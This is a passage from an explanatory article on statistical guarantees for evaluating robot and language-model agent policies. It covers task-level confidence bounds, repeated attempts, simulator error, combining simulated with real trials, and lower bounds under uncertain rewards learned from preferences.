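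Suppose one robot survives 99.9% of episodes in 95% of warehouses and half its episodes in the rest. Another survives 97.4% of episodes in every warehouse. Both have about a 0.974 probability of surviving the next episode in a randomly chosen warehouse. But the first robot's survival probability is at least 0.99 in 95% of warehouses. The second robot never reaches 0.99, though it exceeds 0.95 in every warehouse. Schnitzer and colleagues consider the guarantee about average performance more useful for a robot that will work in one warehouse for a long time, and the single-episode guarantee better suited to medicine, where even one failure may be unacceptable.

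A guarantee about average performance also implies a weaker guarantee about the next episode. If the survival probability is at least 0.99 in at least 98% of tasks, the policy survives the next episode in a new task with probability at least 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97.

An evaluator can directly bound the next episode's survival probability by running one episode in each of many independently drawn tasks and applying Clopper–Pearson. Extra episodes in the same task are also useful, although Schnitzer and colleagues argue that they are wasted because they aren't independent. The proportion of episodes survived in a task lies between 0 and 1, and its expected value across tasks is exactly the survival probability of the next episode. The evaluator can therefore treat each task's proportion as one observation and apply the sound methods for mean reward. There are still only as many observations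 as tasks, but each is less noisy.

### Repeated attempts by language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents, which they often test with several attempts at each of a small number of tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the model Sonnet made five attempts at each of 87 tasks. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between attempts at the same task, so ρ, the share of the variance that is between tasks, is 0.78. The 435 attempts give about as much information as 106 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if all 435 were independent is about half as wide as it should be.

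*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups attempts by task in its statistical comparisons. The best agent passed 74 of 75 attempts, five at each of 15 tasks. If the attempts were independent, the 95% lower bound on its success probability would be 0.94. But even a perfect record on 15 randomly chosen tasks would support a lower bound of only 0.82 for a new task.

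Repeating attempts is more useful for comparing agents on a fixed set of tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. An agent's score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their data imply that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a one-point improvement about 36.

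### When the simulator is slightly wrong

Vincent and colleagues show how a known limit α on the simulator's error changes a bound. For every x, the real probability of a return of x or less exceeds the simulated probability by at most α.

If the evaluator ignores this gap, the bound holds less often than it should. For the DKW bound on mean return, the error rate can rise from δ to

$$\delta_{\text{real}}=e^{-2n(\varepsilon-\alpha)^2},$$

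where ε is the margin of the one-sided DKW band. With 1,000 simulated episodes and a nominal confidence level of 95%, a gap of 0.01 reduces the guaranteed level to 81%, and a gap of 0.02 reduces it to 50%. With 10,000 episodes, even a gap of 0.01 leaves practically no guarantee. More simulation narrows the margin for sampling error, which was also absorbing some of the simulator's error.

To restore the confidence level, the evaluator has to widen the bound:

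- For the failure probability, add α to the upper bound. After 1,000 episodes without a failure, α = 0.02 raises it from 0.003 to 0.023.
- For the mean return, replace ε with ε + α. The robot that falls after 500 steps in 20 of 1,000 episodes had a lower bound of 951, and α = 0.01 reduces it to 941.
- For a quantile, use a more extreme one. With α = 0.01, a lower bound on the simulated 4% quantile is also a lower bound on the real 5% quantile.

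However many episodes the evaluator simulates, the failure bound can't fall below α.

Vincent and colleagues tested these adjustments by making the robot's starting state vary by different amounts in the "simulated" and "real" versions of a task. For the Ant robot, bounds that allowed for gaps of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 kept the required confidence level whenever the true gap was within the allowance. For Half Cheetah, the confidence level of an unadjusted quantile bound was never lower than their formula predicted. It rose when the real starting states varied less than the simulated ones, although the formula predicted a loss.

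The limit α on the gap between simulation and reality may be hard to specify. Simulation alone can't reveal it, and measuring it can take as much real testing as the simulator was supposed to save. If a policy almost never fails in simulation, showing that the gap in failure probability is at most 0.01 means showing that the real failure probability is at most about 0.01. At 95% confidence, that takes 299 real episodes without a failure, after which the simulated bound is unnecessary. An evaluator with no good estimate of α can still report how large the gap could be without changing the decision. If the limit on failures is 1% and the simulated bound is 0.3%, the policy remains acceptable as long as the gap is no more than 0.7 percentage points.

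### Combining simulation with a few real trials

Real trials can also correct the simulator's average error without a prior limit on it. SureSim, a method by Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tests a policy in n real environments and in simulated copies of them, then adds N environments that exist only in simulation. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ a simulated one, the estimate of the real mean is

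$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i.$$

The first term corrects the simulated average in the second term, as in DR-PPI. If all the environments come from the same distribution, a betting interval for this estimate is valid for any number of trials, however inaccurate the simulator is.

Badithela and colleagues tried this on a robot arm trained to put a tomato on a plate, which they tested with other objects. They tested 60 objects both on the real robot and in simulation, and 700 more only in simulation. The 90% interval for the mean score was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For another policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. When they tested that policy only from easier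 starting positions, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

This pattern follows from the variance of the differences $Y_i-f_i$. If the real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$ have the same variance, the differences vary less than the real scores only when the correlation between real and simulated scores exceeds one half. Averaging several simulated runs for each real one helps because it reduces the noise in $f_i$. Badithela and colleagues averaged 20 runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point.

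The experiments don't quite meet the condition on the environments. The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, but the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection. The researchers removed objects with no real counterpart, but the rest may still have been easier or harder to handle than the original ones. If the policy scored 0.05 higher in simulation on the extra objects than on the original ones, the estimate would be about 0.046 too high, and the interval doesn't account for this error.

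MetaFine, a test system for delicate robot tasks, uses a similar method. It comes from a 2026 paper titled *Beyond Binary Success*, a title shared with the paper that introduced N-SCORE. MetaFine calculates separate betting intervals for the average difference and the simulated mean, assigns about 90% of the permitted error to the difference, and adds the intervals together. One version of SureSim also does this, but its intervals narrowed more slowly as the number of simulations grew.

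These methods don't help much with rare failures. Suppose a robot survives all 60 of its real trials and all of its simulated ones. The 95% upper bound on the probability that it fails in reality after surviving in simulation is 4.9%. The 60 real trials alone give the same bound on the failure probability.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

All these bounds take the reward function as given. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want, but people can say which of two episodes they prefer. Many different reward functions may fit those preferences.

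Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, bound a policy's performance across the reward functions that fit. They used Atari games and hid the scores from the method, which received 12 demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If R(τ) is the total reward of episode τ, they assume that people prefer $\tau_j$ to $\tau_i$ with probability

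$$\frac{e^{\kappa R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\kappa R(\tau_i)}+e^{\kappa R(\tau_j)}},$$

where κ measures how reliable the rankings are. The reward is a weighted sum of 64 features of the game screen that a neural network has learned. Given a prior, the rankings make some sets of weights more probable than others, and the method draws 200,000 sets in proportion to their probability. It then calculates the policy's mean return under each set. The 5th percentile of those means is the 95% lower bound.

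In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing stayed alive until the emulator stopped the game after 99,994 steps. Its mean return over the possible reward functions was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained policies. In the actual game it scored 0, while the trained policy scored 2,587. The lower bounds ranked the two correctly, at −1,557 for the policy that did nothing and 31.5 for the trained one. Many of the reward functions that fitted the rankings gave a small reward for every step, but others penalised doing nothing, and those penalties added up over nearly 100,000 steps.

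The bound can also be too low for a good policy. In Breakout, a policy with an average score of 401 had a lower bound of −370, while one that never released the ball had a bound of 1.0 and scored 0. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the rankings gave little information about games with much higher scores. After Brown and colleagues added one episode from each policy to the rankings, the bounds changed to 289 for the good policy and −13.5 for the other.

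More test episodes could not have had the same effect as those two extra rankings. The bound in Beam Rider would stay near −1,557 after a million more games of doing nothing, because it reflects uncertainty about what people want rather than sampling error. The 95% is also a Bayesian probability, which here depends on the prior, the learned features and the assumed link between rewards and rankings. If no weighting of those features matches what people want, the bound can be wrong however many rankings they provide.

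The calculation also treats the policy's average feature totals as exact, although they are estimated from a finite number of episodes. To cover both kinds of uncertainty, an evaluator would have to put confidence bounds on those totals and use the least favourable values within them for each set of weights.
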